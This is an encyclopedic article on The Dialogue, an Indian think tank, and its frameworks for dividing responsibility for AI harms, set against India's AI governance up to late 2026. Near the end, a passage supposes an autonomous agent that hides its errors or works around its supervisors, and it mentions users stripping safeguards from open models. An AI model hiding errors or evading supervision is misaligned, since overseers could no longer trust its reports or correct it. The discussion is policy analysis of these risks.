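# The Dialogue: a New Delhi think tank and its work on AI governance in India

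## The organisation and the Indian debate it works in

The Dialogue is a think tank in New Delhi that works on technology policy. Its founding director is Kazim Rizvi, a lawyer. Its two main reports on artificial intelligence, from 2023 and 2024, are about who should be responsible when an AI system causes harm. Since July 2024 it has also run the secretariat of CoRE-AI, a coalition on responsible AI. India has no general AI law. For most of the organisation's life the government has relied on published principles and companies' cooperation, and ministers began to speak of legislation only in the autumn of 2026.

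### Founding, people and fields of work

The founding date comes from Rizvi's own account. In a December 2018 interview, Crayon Data's *In conversation with Kazim Rizvi on AI, privacy and cross-border data flows*, he said that "a few frustrated Indians" founded The Dialogue in 2017. The year is probably right because the founding was still recent, though it may be when the work began rather than when the organisation was formally registered.

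No public description of The Dialogue cited here gives its legal form or headcount. Inc42's *Kazim Rizvi*, a profile on an Indian start-up news site, calls it a "horizontal institution" for policy research, public discourse and capacity building. ITIF's *Kazim Rizvi*, on the site of a Washington technology think tank, calls it a "public policy think-tank". An Indian non-profit can be a trust, a society or a "section 8" company. Section 8 companies file yearly accounts in a central register that anyone can search for a small fee, while disclosure by trusts and societies varies from state to state. Without the legal form, an outsider does not know where to look for The Dialogue's accounts.

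Before The Dialogue, Rizvi worked in the office of the politician Jay Panda and then led energy policy communications at the British High Commission in New Delhi, according to People Matters' *Kazim Rizvi*. This background may help explain why the organisation puts as much weight on convening officials and companies as on research.

The organisation works mostly on internet law. Its staff write a column, *The Dialogue*, for the Indian legal publisher SCC Online. The column's page lists privacy, online safety, encryption, financial and health technology, e-commerce, online gaming, the future of work and intermediary liability (when a platform is legally responsible for what its users post). The list does not include AI, although Rizvi was already giving interviews on the subject in 2018.

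One member of staff, senior research associate Kamesh Shekar, has a public profile that lists AI governance as a field. The profile, Internet Society's undated biography *Kamesh Shekar*, also lists surveillance technology, misinformation and platform liability. Shekar trained in public policy, media studies and social science. The organisation also has outside advisers. University of Leeds' *Professor Subhajit Basu appointed International Advisor of The Dialogue* announces the appointment of Basu, a professor of law and technology, who hoped to use the post to amplify the voice of the Global South. The notice also praises the think tank's "credible and constructive voice", though such praise is to be expected from a new adviser's university.

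### The Pennsylvania ranking

SCC Online's page also says that the University of Pennsylvania, in its 2021 rankings, put The Dialogue among the world's top ten think tanks to watch. The ranking is in the *2020 Global Go To Think Tank Index Report* (McGann, 2021), which lists 109 institutions under the heading "Think Tanks to Watch in 2020", with "Dialogue (India)" ninth. The report came out in January 2021, which accounts for the year in the claim.

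The entry contains only a name and a country, so matching it to The Dialogue is an inference, but a fairly safe one, since the name, the country and a place in the top ten all fit. ThePrint's *More visible & vocal*, an article on the growth of Indian think tanks, cites the same index and lists "Dialogue India" in ninth place. This is most likely the same entry with the brackets left out, though it looks like the name of another body.

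The list measured reputation. McGann defined the category as think tanks with excellent research and innovative advances in the previous 24 months. To choose them, his programme invited 44,992 people, 1,192 of them in India, to take a survey, and about 9 per cent (3,974) completed some or all of it. A newcomer needed ten nominations to reach the ballot, and expert panels made the final selection. McGann wrote that the programme worked without field research, a budget or staff, that it could not remove bias entirely, and that inclusion was not an endorsement.

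Another reason for caution is that the Hoover Institution and Brookings, both about a century old, rank first and second on this list of institutions to watch. This suggests that many respondents voted for names they already knew. Ninth place on such a list is a real sign of visibility for an organisation about three years old, but it is not evidence about the quality of The Dialogue's AI work, because both of its main AI reports came later.

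McGann counted 612 think tanks in India, more than in any country except the United States and China. Several of the researchers ThePrint interviewed expected the field to split into specialists, with technology as one of the growing areas. But Sanjay Kumar of the Centre for the Study of Developing Societies, an older Delhi institute, told ThePrint that think tanks had gained more visibility than influence on policy, and that their main effect was on public debate.

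### From strategy to guidelines, 2018 to 2025

Indian AI policy began as development policy. In June 2018 NITI Aayog, the government's policy advisory body, published a national AI strategy under the slogan "AI for All". It named five areas where AI could serve public needs: health care, agriculture, education, cities and transport. One chapter covered ethics and privacy and proposed ethics councils at research centres and sector-specific privacy guidelines, but most of the paper was about research, skills and adoption.

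NITI Aayog returned to the subject in 2021 with two papers on responsible AI, neither of which had legal force. In the first, from February, it derived seven principles from the Indian constitution, including safety, equality, privacy, transparency and accountability. The second, from August, covered how government, companies and research bodies could apply them.

Two terms describe the pattern those papers set. *Principle-based regulation* means rules that state a goal and leave the means to regulators and firms. If a bank uses an AI system to decide on loans, a principle-based rule would require it to treat applicants fairly and be able to explain a refusal, while a prescriptive rule would name the statistical test for fairness, the permitted error and the form of the explanation. Principle-based rules stay useful for longer when the technology changes quickly, and they let a banking regulator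 and a health regulator apply the same goal in different ways. However, a firm cannot be sure beforehand that it has complied, and a rejected applicant has little definite to point to in a complaint.

*Voluntary commitments*, or self-regulation, are standards that companies adopt without legal compulsion. They can be as detailed as a statute, but no authority can fine a company merely for dropping one. Any force they have comes from reputation, from contracts in which a customer insists on them, or from the prospect that a regulator will later make them compulsory. Broad principles can also be binding law, but Indian policy has mostly used principles that companies follow by choice.

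The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), which leads national AI policy, told parliament in April 2023 that it was not considering a law to regulate AI. On 1 March 2024, about a week after a row over an answer by Google's Gemini about Prime Minister Narendra Modi, MeitY sent an advisory to online platforms. An advisory is a letter on how the ministry reads existing law, in this case the rules under the Information Technology Act. This one came close to a licensing rule because it told platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering "under-testing" or unreliable AI models to users in India.

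Start-up founders protested, and lawyers doubted that the ministry could create such a duty by letter. Within days a junior minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, said it was aimed at large platforms, not start-ups. MeitY replaced the text on 15 March. It dropped the permission requirement but kept the duties to warn users that a model's output might be unreliable and to label synthetic content. Neither of the frameworks MeitY published in 2025 restored the permission requirement.

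The first of these appeared in January 2025, when MeitY published a report by a subcommittee on AI governance for comment. The subcommittee worked under an advisory group chaired by the government's Principal Scientific Adviser. It favoured examining an AI system over its whole life, from development through deployment to wide use, and considering all the parties involved at each stage. It mainly recommended a committee to coordinate the ministries and regulators that already dealt with AI, a technical secretariat to advise that committee, and a database of AI incidents. It also wanted the government to seek voluntary transparency commitments from industry.

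A second committee, under Balaraman Ravindran of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, turned this groundwork into the India AI Governance Guidelines, which MeitY released on 5 November 2025. They do not bind anyone. At their centre are seven principles called *sutras*, a Sanskrit word for a thread or a short rule, which the committee adapted from a report for India's central bank:

- trust is the foundation
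- people first
- innovation over restraint
- fairness and equity
- accountability
- understandable by design
- safety, resilience and sustainability

The third shapes the document most. The committee wrote that, other things being equal, responsible innovation should come before cautionary restraint. It judged that existing laws on information technology, data protection, consumer rights and crime could deal with many of the risks, and that India did not need a separate AI law at that stage. Where existing laws had gaps, it favoured targeted amendments. It wanted responsibility to depend on a party's function, the level of risk and the care the party had taken. It also said companies should adopt voluntary measures, publish transparency reports and give people a way to complain.

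The committee proposed three bodies to run the system. An AI Governance Group, drawn from ministries and regulators, would set overall policy and coordinate it. A Technology and Policy Expert Committee would advise the group. The AI Safety Institute, which the government had already announced, would test AI systems, study risks and help draft standards. Existing regulators, such as the central bank in finance, would remain responsible for enforcement. The plan therefore depends on the strength of each sector's regulator, and an AI system that doesn't clearly belong to one sector may have no obvious supervisor.

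### The turn towards a law in 2026

In February 2026 India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. It was the fourth in a series of intergovernmental meetings that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, and the first in the Global South. The summit focused on access to AI and its uses for development, and its joint declaration was non-binding. Leading AI companies, including Indian ones, voluntarily committed there to share aggregated data on how people use AI and to test their models in more languages.

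In the same month, MeitY amended its rules for online platforms to require labels on synthetic audio, images and video. The amendments also cut the time platforms have to remove unlawful content after an official order to three hours. So India already had binding rules on deepfakes (realistic fakes of a person's face or voice) when the argument about a wider law began.

By the end of September the government had begun to say that India might need a dedicated AI law. Pattanaik (2026) started from this change in *From Guidelines to Law*, an opinion article in the Review of Democracy, and argued that the content of such a law matters more than whether it passes. The article recommended following the approach of the European Union's AI Act, which sets stricter duties for riskier uses, and holding the state to the same standard as business. The second recommendation has practical importance in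 India because police forces and welfare departments there use AI systems themselves.

On 8 October Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister in charge of MeitY, announced that a consultation paper on AI regulation would be released within a month (Hindustan Times, *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month*, 2026). He said the "time has come" to regulate AI (Business Today, *'Time has come'*, 2026). A consultation paper is an early step, in which the ministry sets out options and collects comments before deciding whether to draft a bill.

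Vaishnaw put safety first and dwelt on deepfakes, according to *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026), a story from the news agency IANS carried by Prokerala. He said legislation alone could not govern AI and called for a "techno-legal solution", a phrase Indian officials use for building legal requirements into the technology itself, for instance by marking synthetic images when a system creates them. He added that industry would have to take the primary responsibility for dealing with the risks. Aryan (2026), in *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw*, listed skilling, inclusivity and the restriction of harm among the planned themes. None of this settled the form of the rules, which could be a new statute, a set of technical standards or a firmer version of the Guidelines.

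Two weeks later, at a conference in New Delhi on 23 October, Vaishnaw said more definitely that the risks of AI now warranted a law, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). The article reported that only months earlier the government had seen no need for a cross-sector law. EconoTimes is a minor outlet, but Mathrubhumi (2026), a large Malayalam-language daily, also reported that consultations on legislation were to start in the coming weeks.

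The one-month deadline passed on 8 November. On 6 December, Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that the ministry attributed the consultation paper's delay to the progress of the most capable models. The newspaper placed the delay in the context of worldwide concern over AI and encryption. The non-binding Guidelines, released thirteen months earlier, were at that point still the government's only general framework for AI.

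## How it divides responsibility for AI harms

*Principles for Enabling Responsible AI Innovations in India* (2023), by Shekar, Sahiba and two other researchers at The Dialogue, divides the work of preventing harm from AI among three parties. The *AI developer* designs, trains and tests a system. The *AI deployer*, such as a bank or hospital, puts it to use. The *impact population* is everyone who uses the system or is affected by it. An organisation that both builds and uses a system has the duties of both developer and deployer.

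The Dialogue criticized most of the literature on AI risk for dealing only with developers. It compared AI to the cylinders of cooking gas that many Indian homes use. Even if the manufacturer takes every reasonable precaution, a household that mishandles a cylinder can cause an accident. Likewise, a careful developer cannot stop a deployer from misusing a system, so rules for developers alone will miss part of the problem.

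The complaint is somewhat overstated. The paper concedes in a footnote that the European Union's AI Act and the risk framework of the American standards agency NIST both deal with several parties, and its summary of a Brazilian bill mentions civil liability for operators as well as providers. The gas cylinder analogy also fits some cases better than others, since a household handles its own cylinder but a person refused a loan has never used the bank's software.

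### Impact, harm and the five problems

The framework depends on a distinction between impacts and harms. An *impact* is a measurable fault in a system's output, such as its rate of wrong predictions. A *harm* is the injury that follows when someone acts on that output. Developers are mostly responsible for impacts, and deployers turn them into harms when they rely on faulty outputs to make decisions. With generative AI, the public can also turn impacts into harms, for instance by passing on a chatbot's false statement.

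The distinction gives each party something definite to look for, but it works less well when software acts on its own output. If a bank's system refuses loans automatically, no one reviews a wrong prediction before the loan is refused, and the deployer's important decision was the earlier choice to automate.

Shekar and colleagues then applied the distinction to five problems, which they chose because these had somewhat more reported cases than others. For each problem, they used a literature review to list causes by party and by stage. The table gives one example of each.

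| Problem | Developer | Deployer | Impact population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | Training data contain too few people from some groups | A court uses a tool for predicting reoffending to set the length of a sentence | No cause listed |
| False predictions | Police data carry old prejudices into the model | Staff trust the computer's result blindly | No cause listed |
| Copyright infringement | The training data include protected works used without a contract | The buyer does not check what the training data contained | Users reuse output without crediting the source |
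| Privacy infringement | The developer uses personal data for a new purpose | Street cameras for tracking crime record every passer-by | Users type confidential information into a chatbot |
| Information disorder (false or misleading content) | The model learns from users' feedback without safeguards | The service has too many users to police | Users share false output |

A human check can fail if staff are afraid to overrule the system. In one case described in the paper, a hospital denied a patient pain medication because its software had confused the patient's medical history with a dog's. The patient tried to correct the record, but the doctors were afraid to override the system. The paper concludes that staff need the authority to overrule a system, and protection when they do.

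The five full lists contain 50 causes, of which 31 are on the developer's side, 13 on the deployer's and six on the impact population's. These counts don't measure blame, but most of the causes in a framework designed to look beyond developers are still on the developer's side. Two of the six also seem misplaced. The copyright and privacy lists both put the lack of a human to handle complaints under the impact population, although the authors describe it as a gap at the deployer's end.

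### The duties at each stage

The developer's work has five stages, which the authors adapted from the OECD and NIST:

1. **Plan and design.** Executives and specialists decide what the system is for. They should consult the people it will affect, set acceptable error rates and let outside experts and community members observe the process. The authors also suggest a "fairness index" covering the idea's relevance, its reach across different groups, its fit with unequal conditions and its risks.
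2. **Collect and process data.** Data scientists should check that the data represent the population, look for historical bias and record where everything came from.
3. **Build and use the model.** Engineers choose and train the model. They should reduce bias, protect privacy and find ways to explain the results.
4. **Verification and validation.** Human reviewers should examine the outputs, and testers should try the system under varied conditions and assess its likely effects on different groups.
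5. **Deployment and operationalisation.** The developer pilots the system and prepares it for customers. It should decide when a person must step in, and can write a user guide that warns deployers about problems found in testing.

When governments use AI in decisions about people's lives and freedoms, The Dialogue wants the models to be explainable from the start. It considers adding explanations to an opaque model afterwards insufficient, because the state owes people reasons for its decisions.

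The deployer takes over at a sixth stage, when it buys the system and starts using it in its work. It should review outputs before acting on them, let staff override them, compare results across groups and commission regular audits. It should also check the seller's security, obtain people's consent before collecting their data and provide redress when something goes wrong. Some of these duties require more control over the system than a buyer may have. The paper suggests, for example, that a deployer could correct bias by adjusting the algorithm or retraining it, which a small lender renting a model over the internet probably cannot do.

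A seventh stage, direct usage, covers members of the public who use a system themselves. They have a duty to be aware of the risks, learn about AI and be careful with the information they enter or share.

The same principle can require different things of different parties. For a developer, according to the paper, accountability may mean better internal processes and supervision by the board. For a deployer, it may mean open processes that are answerable to the impact population. So the developer answers mainly to its own directors, while the deployer answers to its customers or patients. This division is practical, since a bank's customer usually knows the bank but may never learn who made its software. But it also means that the developer owes the public less of a direct explanation, even though it has the larger share of the listed causes of harm.

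### A biased credit model, stage by stage

The discussion of exclusion opens with lending platforms that use data on education, employment and social media. Some reportedly charged higher interest to people from colleges serving historically vulnerable groups, or denied them credit. The case below extends that example, and all its numbers are invented. In it, a software company builds a credit model and sells it to an Indian lender.

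At the planning stage, the company decides to predict default from income, work history and college. It consults nobody from the colleges that mainly serve poor rural students. Its executives should have consulted people from these colleges and set a limit on how far error rates could differ between groups.

The company then collects records of 100,000 old loans, of which only 2,000 went to graduates of these colleges. Earlier lenders had charged those graduates more, so more of them defaulted. The data scientists should have traced this history. Adding more records of the same kind would not have solved the problem, a point Shekar and colleagues make about historical bias in general.

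While building the model, the engineers let it treat a degree from the college as a sign of risk. Among people who would repay, it wrongly rates 30 per cent of the college's graduates as risky, against 10 per cent of everyone else. This gap of 20 percentage points is the impact. It exists before any lender uses the model, and the engineers should have looked for it.

The testers have another chance to find the problem. They run the model on 10,000 past borrowers who repaid, 200 of them from these colleges. The model misjudges 60 of the 200 and 980 of the other 9,800. Its overall error rate is 10.4 per cent, below the company's limit of 12 per cent, so it passes. Comparing the two groups would have shown error rates of 30 per cent and 10 per cent. The pilot before release uses the same mix of borrowers and doesn't reveal the problem either, so the user guide contains no warning.

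The harm begins when the lender refuses loans. In the first year, 5,000 graduates of these colleges who would have repaid apply for loans. The model rates 1,500 of them as risky, and the lender refuses all 1,500. At the error rate for other applicants, it would have refused 500, so the bias accounts for 1,000 refusals. If loan officers had reviewed every poor rating and reversed 1,000 of the 1,500, the harm would have been two-thirds smaller. The impact would have been the same, because the model would still have been wrong about 30 per cent of these graduates. The lender should have arranged that review and tracked its refusals by group.

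The applicants could have done very little to prevent their exclusion, since they never use the model and see only a refusal. The paper is right to attribute none of the causes of exclusion to them.

Indian financial policy has since moved towards similar duties for lenders. According to NeGD, the government's e-governance division, the August 2025 report that supplied the seven sutras also proposed risk-based audits, incident reporting and board-approved AI policies for regulated financial firms.

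### The 2024 guidelines for finance and healthcare

The Dialogue's second main report, *Towards Trustworthy AI: Sectoral Guidelines for Responsible Adoption*, applied the same approach to two sectors in which mistakes are costly. Sahiba (2024), in *Navigating the AI Horizon*, summarised it for the website Tech Policy Press. Sahiba, then a senior programme manager working on AI at The Dialogue, wrote the report with Rama Veda Shree, Bhoomika Agarwal and Shekar. From a review of existing AI regulations they took nine principles:

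- transparency and explainability
- accountability
- fair treatment, without discrimination
- safe and reliable operation
- people's freedom to decide for themselves
- privacy, including the protection of personal data
- sustainability, both social and environmental
- oversight and governance
- contestability

Contestability, which generally means being able to challenge a decision, is the most useful addition for someone like the refused borrower. The 2023 paper treated redress as one of several duties under transparency.

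The report pairs technical tools, which concern the system itself and how people test it, with non-technical ones, which concern the organisation and the people around it. Sahiba illustrates this with transparency and explainability. In finance, the technical tools are documentation, audits and the choice of model, while the non-technical ones are regulatory compliance, ethics committees and user education. In healthcare, the technical tools are interpretable systems, third-party audits and user-friendly interfaces, while the non-technical ones include work with experts, informed consent and training for health professionals and students. Sahiba adds that one tool can serve several principles.

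In the credit example, a lender that insisted on a model whose reasons its loan officers could follow might have noticed that the college was lowering people's scores. An audit would have helped only if the auditor compared groups. Sahiba's short account leaves out such details, which determine whether these tools work. Regulatory compliance is an odd item on the list, since a bank has to obey the law anyway.

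### Competing duties and the question of who pays

Neither set of principles is ranked, although the duties can conflict. Shekar and colleagues give two examples. A privacy technique that blurs individual records can reduce the influence of small groups on the data, and so add to their exclusion. A more diverse dataset may contain more copyrighted work. They tell developers to confront such trade-offs but do not say which duty should take priority, which leaves the hardest choices to each company. They call their strategies indicative and write that each principle would deserve a study of its own, which is a fair limit for a first paper.

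The paper leaves a larger gap on compensation. It lists "compensating for damages" among the remedies a deployer may need to offer, but gives developers no matching duty. A later chapter on the government's role recommends that regulators recognise "distributed accountability", under which each party's responsibilities and liabilities vary with the impact and harm it could cause. The paper gives no method for working out each party's share.

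In the credit example, the software company could have prevented most of the 1,000 extra refusals by comparing groups, and the lender could have prevented most of them by reviewing poor ratings, so each can blame the other. The framework suggests that a refused applicant should go to the lender first, which is sensible. Whether the lender could then recover money from the company would depend on their contract and on general law.

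The government's Guidelines of November 2025 go a little further. Vikaspedia's *India AI Governance Guidelines* describes a system of graded liability that depends partly on due diligence, which distinguishes a lender that reviewed its refusals from one that did not. But the system still gives no way to divide liability when both parties have been careless, as in this case.

Any such division also needs evidence of where the fault arose. According to Mondaq's *Report on AI Governance Guidelines*, which covers the government's earlier draft report, responsibility is hard to assign because there is a lack of ways to trace data, models and actors across an AI system's life. The 2023 paper partly addresses this by recommending that developers document every stage and publish their audit reports, and suggesting that deployers keep a registry of data flows and risks. With those records, an investigator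 could trace the credit model's bias to the old loans and the engineers' use of the college. But unless the law requires these records, companies with a lot to hide would have little reason to keep them.

### How much to ask of affected people

The duties of the impact population are reasonable for people who choose to use a system and control what they put into it. One of the paper's examples is a Samsung employee who accidentally disclosed confidential company information to a generative AI tool. Better awareness might have prevented that. Most people can also check a claim before sharing it.

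Other duties are too demanding. The Dialogue recommends that affected people keep up with AI through research papers, conferences and webinars, and understand that many developers and deployers follow *caveat emptor*, or "buyer beware". But a farmer who is refused a loan, for example, is unlikely to attend a machine learning conference and is not the buyer of the lender's model.

Shekar and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They write that help from companies and the public sector is essential for spreading awareness and skills, and that this work should take account of children, elderly and disabled people, and other vulnerable groups. This addresses people's lack of knowledge but not their lack of access. An applicant who understood algorithmic bias perfectly still couldn't see the model's error rates. A reason for the refusal and someone at the lender who could reverse it would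 help, and only the deployer can provide those.

### When the developer loses control

The three-party scheme assumes that a developer can keep correcting its system after release. This often fails for open-source AI, because anyone can download a model and change it. Shekar and Meemansa Agarwal, both of The Dialogue, wrote a chapter on this problem for *Democratising AI* (Chandola and Sarma, 2026), a collection from the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank. Shekar was by then The Dialogue's associate director for strategy and research and led its work on AI and privacy. The collection came out in February 2026 but grew out of a workshop a year earlier, and the chapter still refers to India's AI Safety Institute as a proposal.

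Shekar and Agarwal describe openness as a spectrum, from models whose developers publish the code, the training details and the *weights* (the numbers a model has learned) to models that outsiders cannot access. Once the weights are public, the developer cannot block a harmful user, detect misuse or withdraw a faulty version, because copies remain in circulation. Users can remove the safeguards or retrain the model to write phishing emails. A licence may forbid this, but Shekar and Agarwal acknowledge that there is no practical way to make users comply.

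Their main proposal is to move the developer's duties to before release. They recommend removing dangerous material from the training data, releasing models in stages and letting *red-teamers* (testers who attack a system to find its weaknesses) retrain the model before the public can. After release, they want a project's maintainers, its contributors and a rotating group of reviewers to share oversight, and they want a public repository of incidents to reveal patterns.

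They also warn against laws that would hold developers liable for everything that modified versions of their models produce. This is persuasive when a stranger deliberately removes a safeguard, but less so when the fault was in the original model. If the software company in the credit example had published its model openly, and a lender had adapted it without changing the weight it gave to colleges, the company would still have caused the bias.

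The 2023 paper suggests who should be responsible for later changes to a model. Under its rule on overlapping roles, a lender that retrains an open model becomes a developer as well as a deployer and takes on both sets of duties. That would work for a bank, which is regulated and easy to identify. But Shekar and Agarwal do not say who would be responsible for a model that an anonymous user has altered, and the volunteers who would share oversight have no power to recall it.

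## What it wants from Indian AI rules

The fullest account of what The Dialogue wants from the Indian government is in the last main chapter of the 2023 paper by Shekar and three colleagues on its staff. They ask regulators to adopt the paper's division of duties among developers, deployers and affected people, which they think would need coordination among Indian regulators, with other countries, and between the government and companies. The copy on the website of GigaNet, an academic network on internet governance, is marked "Not for Circulation", so a later version may differ.

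### Coordination among Indian regulators

Several Indian regulators already have some authority over AI, and The Dialogue worries that they would treat the framework differently. One might adopt it while another ignored it, or both might adopt it but interpret it in conflicting ways. Companies would then be unsure what the rules required, and some could arrange their business to fall under the more lenient regulator, a practice called regulatory arbitrage.

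The paper calls a single AI regulation for the whole country the "ideal" long-term answer. It cites a minister's June 2023 promise of such rules, made two months after MeitY told parliament that it was not considering a law. For the short term, the paper recommends high-level coordination of India's existing laws and regulators.

Some of those laws, such as those on data protection, consumer protection, competition and copyright, apply in every sector. The Dialogue wants the government to agree first on a definition of AI, so that companies know which laws cover them. Officials would then remove overlaps and conflicts, and extend the older laws to recognise the three-party division of duties. For example, India's data protection bill would have required some companies to appoint a privacy officer. A company may have another officer who handles AI problems, including privacy, and coordinated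 laws would make clear which of them does what.

Other rules apply to only one sector. A payment service that uses AI may need authorisation from the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, which licenses some financial technology firms directly and regulates others indirectly through their partner banks. An AI tool for comparing insurance policies could need approval from the insurance regulator. Each regulator would adapt the common principles to its own sector.

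The plan is practical because the sector regulators already have staff, legal powers and knowledge of their industries. But the chapter names no body to coordinate them and provides no way to settle disagreements between them. The government's January 2025 report later proposed a committee for that job.

### Cooperation with other countries

Shekar and colleagues suggest several principles for dealing with other governments. Under "balanced discretion", each country could adapt the framework to its own needs while keeping its purpose, and would set fair procedures for any exemptions. Under the "Trinity thumb rule", governments would pursue safety, cooperation and growth together without sacrificing any of them. This rule is hard to apply when two of the goals conflict. If a safety test would delay a useful medical product by six months, a regulator couldn't use the rule to decide whether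 to require the test.

The paper also lists places where India could promote the framework: the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, which India chaired in 2023; the Quad, which joins India with Australia, Japan and the United States; UNESCO, whose 193 members adopted an agreement on AI ethics; and the OECD Development Centre, which it recommends as a channel to developing countries. It argues that agreement should be possible because national frameworks already share many principles. A footnote concedes, however, that transparency may not mean the same thing in Brazil as in the United States. Countries could therefore sign the same principles and still disagree about what a company has to do.

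### Audits and accreditation

The third kind of coordination is between the government and companies. AI developers in India include very large technology companies, small businesses and government agencies. The authors argue that uniform rules might bring compliance, at a cost, but not cooperation. They recommend two "market mechanisms" instead.

One is an audit, in which an independent agency checks a system against the principles for developers or deployers. The other is accreditation, in which the government or a body it authorises certifies good practice for a nominal fee. Accredited companies would gain an advantage over competitors. The process should protect trade secrets, and its standards should be high enough to push companies towards better results for the people their systems affect.

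If a hospital choosing between two diagnostic tools prefers the accredited one, the other tool's developer has a commercial reason to improve. The scheme depends on buyers caring about the certificate and auditors measuring the right things. An auditor who looked only at overall accuracy would miss a bias like the one in the credit example. The chapter leaves open what auditors should measure and what would happen to a company that dropped out.

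### Why principles should outlast detailed rules

Shekar and colleagues prefer principles mainly because they expect principles to survive changes in technology. They use two ideas from the study of technology policy. The *pacing problem* is that technology develops faster than legislatures can write laws. The *Collingridge dilemma*, named after David Collingridge, is that while a government can still control a new technology, it doesn't yet know what harm the technology will do, and by the time it knows more, the technology may be too established to control.

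Their best example is the OECD's 2019 definition of AI, which referred to "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" and left out systems that generate content. A law that copied this wording would not have covered chatbots and image generators a few years later, but a principle such as "do not mislead users" would apply to a chatbot without amendment.

The example supports flexible wording, but a legal principle still needs a definition of the systems it covers, which is why the authors put agreement on a definition first. They also say the risk categories in the European Union's AI Act, a detailed and binding law, let regulators fit in new uses as they appear. A detailed law can therefore last if its drafters leave room for change.

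The Collingridge dilemma also gives a reason to act early. If control becomes harder with time, a government should secure the power to enforce its principles while it still can, even if it fills in the details later. This fits the paper's position that draft *laws* should be based on principles, but it is harder to reconcile with a long period in which companies follow those principles voluntarily.

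### Responses to the government's steps since 2024

There is much less evidence of The Dialogue's views after 2023. Searches found no statement by the organisation or its staff on the March 2024 advisory, the January 2025 report, the November 2025 Guidelines, the February 2026 labelling rules or the 2026 plan for a dedicated law. It may well have commented on some or all of these, because the searches also returned no pages from its own website, where it would be most likely to post its submissions. The 2023 paper shows only how closely its earlier ideas resemble what the government did.

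The advisory of 1 March 2024 had little in common with these proposals. *India's Nimble AI Approach*, a paper from ISAS, a South Asia research institute in Singapore, criticised it for not defining "unreliable" AI, not referring directly to an existing law and not explaining the consequences of ignoring the advisory. Shekar and colleagues had wanted agreed definitions first, and had proposed rewarding good systems with accreditation rather than requiring permission before release. The replacement text of 15 March was closer to their approach. ISAS describes it as putting the onus back on AI firms.

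The January 2025 report was closer still to The Dialogue's position, since it called for ministries and regulators to work together. The November 2025 Guidelines were also closer, since they left enforcement to sector regulators. But these similarities don't show that The Dialogue influenced either document or approved of it.

The rules on synthetic media that took effect on 20 February 2026 require platforms to use filtering technology as well as labels, according to *India targets deepfakes and AI-generated content*, a summary by the law firm Freshfields. The 2023 paper, which had no such scheme for users to rely on, advised them to check several credible sources before sharing a claim, especially one that suited their own beliefs. It also proposed education programmes with tests for unconscious bias. IT for Change (2025), an Indian research and advocacy group, told the ministry that labels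 and user declarations were inadequate against content that spreads quickly. This objection is stronger against individual fact-checking, because a false video can reach many people before careful users have checked it.

On copyright in training data, the chapter on implementation adds only that the Copyright Act of 1957 applies to deployers as well as developers. This leaves open whether India should give AI training a special exception or require payment. A government committee on AI and copyright completed its first working paper in December 2025 and promised a second within two months, but Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026) reported that the second was still not ready in October 2026. Whether The Dialogue has responded to the committee remains to be checked.

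The government began moving towards a dedicated law some months before the minister's announcements of October 2026. In early July S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at MeitY, said that existing laws had dealt with the first problems of AI but that new risks might require legislation (Kumar, 2026, *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*). IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* that Krishnan said on 9 July that the government would begin talks with interested groups and start drafting. The 2023 paper presented a single AI regulation as the long-term ideal but did not specify when it should be introduced or what penalties it should contain.

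Jindal Global University lists Jameela Sahiba, identified as an associate director of The Dialogue, among the contributors on the governance and ethics panel for a white paper on an Indian AI action plan. The list does not attribute any particular proposal to Sahiba, so it is evidence only of participation.

### AI safety and advanced models

The clearest statement on AI safety from The Dialogue's staff is *India’s AI Safety Institute* (Sahiba, 2024), an article dated 22 October 2024, before India had set up its institute. It compares three foreign institutes. Britain set up its institute like a start-up inside government, with flexible staffing. The United States put its own inside the standards agency NIST, which brought together more than 280 organisations to develop guidelines. Singapore converted an existing centre for digital trust. Sahiba wanted India to copy the British flexibility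 and the wide American membership.

The article proposes a "hub-and-spoke" structure. A central office would set the agenda, and the spokes would represent start-ups, large companies, universities, civil society and government bodies. The institute would test systems, help set standards, and advise policymakers and companies. Sahiba wanted the institute to have good funding and researchers who track harms as they appear. India could then use the institute to speak for emerging economies in international talks on safety.

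The article's most important choice is to focus on applications, meaning how organisations such as hospitals, banks or logistics companies use AI. Sahiba calls safety a "socio-technical" problem, one that depends on a society's languages, cultures and institutions as well as on software. For a medical chatbot in India, this could mean testing whether its advice is correct in Tamil and whether patients understand it, since a laboratory abroad could easily miss such faults.

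But some dangers come from the underlying model. If a general-purpose model can help an attacker break into computer systems, it has that ability whether a hospital or a bank uses it, and testing its medical advice would not reveal it. If an institute tested only applications, another body would have to test the models themselves.

Sahiba's article does not discuss autonomous agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) or loss of control, the danger that people could no longer correct or stop a system. Shekar and colleagues come closer to these topics when they advise developers to use red-teaming, which the 2026 chapter on open models also suggests, and to set thresholds at which a system must ask for a human decision. They also want fallbacks for errors, such as a self-driving car switching to a safer mode or asking the driver to take over.

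These are sensible precautions for ordinary failures. They are weaker against an agent that hides its errors or works around its supervisors, because most of them assume the system will report a problem and hand over control. The Dialogue may have discussed this elsewhere. The 2023 paper and Sahiba's article were written before companies used agents as widely as they do now.

The subject became pressing for Indian policy in December 2026, when MeitY cited developments in advanced AI models as its reason for delaying the consultation paper, according to Hindustan Times. The Dialogue's published framework is strongest on biased decisions, wrong predictions and misuse of data, so it is less useful for the ministry's stated concern. The delay also illustrates the pacing problem. Under the 2023 paper's reasoning, the ministry could have published general principles and left the details for later.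 Publishing was also less risky than making a law would be, since the ministry could use a consultation paper to ask questions about new models without answering them.

### The dispute over binding duties

The main opposition to India's reliance on principles comes from digital rights groups. In a submission to MeitY described by The Wire, the Internet Freedom Foundation argued that self-regulation is badly suited to protecting rights. It wanted AI governance to rest on the constitution, particularly Articles 14, 19 and 21, which protect equality, freedoms such as speech, and life and personal liberty. These articles mostly restrain the state, so someone treated unfairly by a private lender would usually still need a statute.

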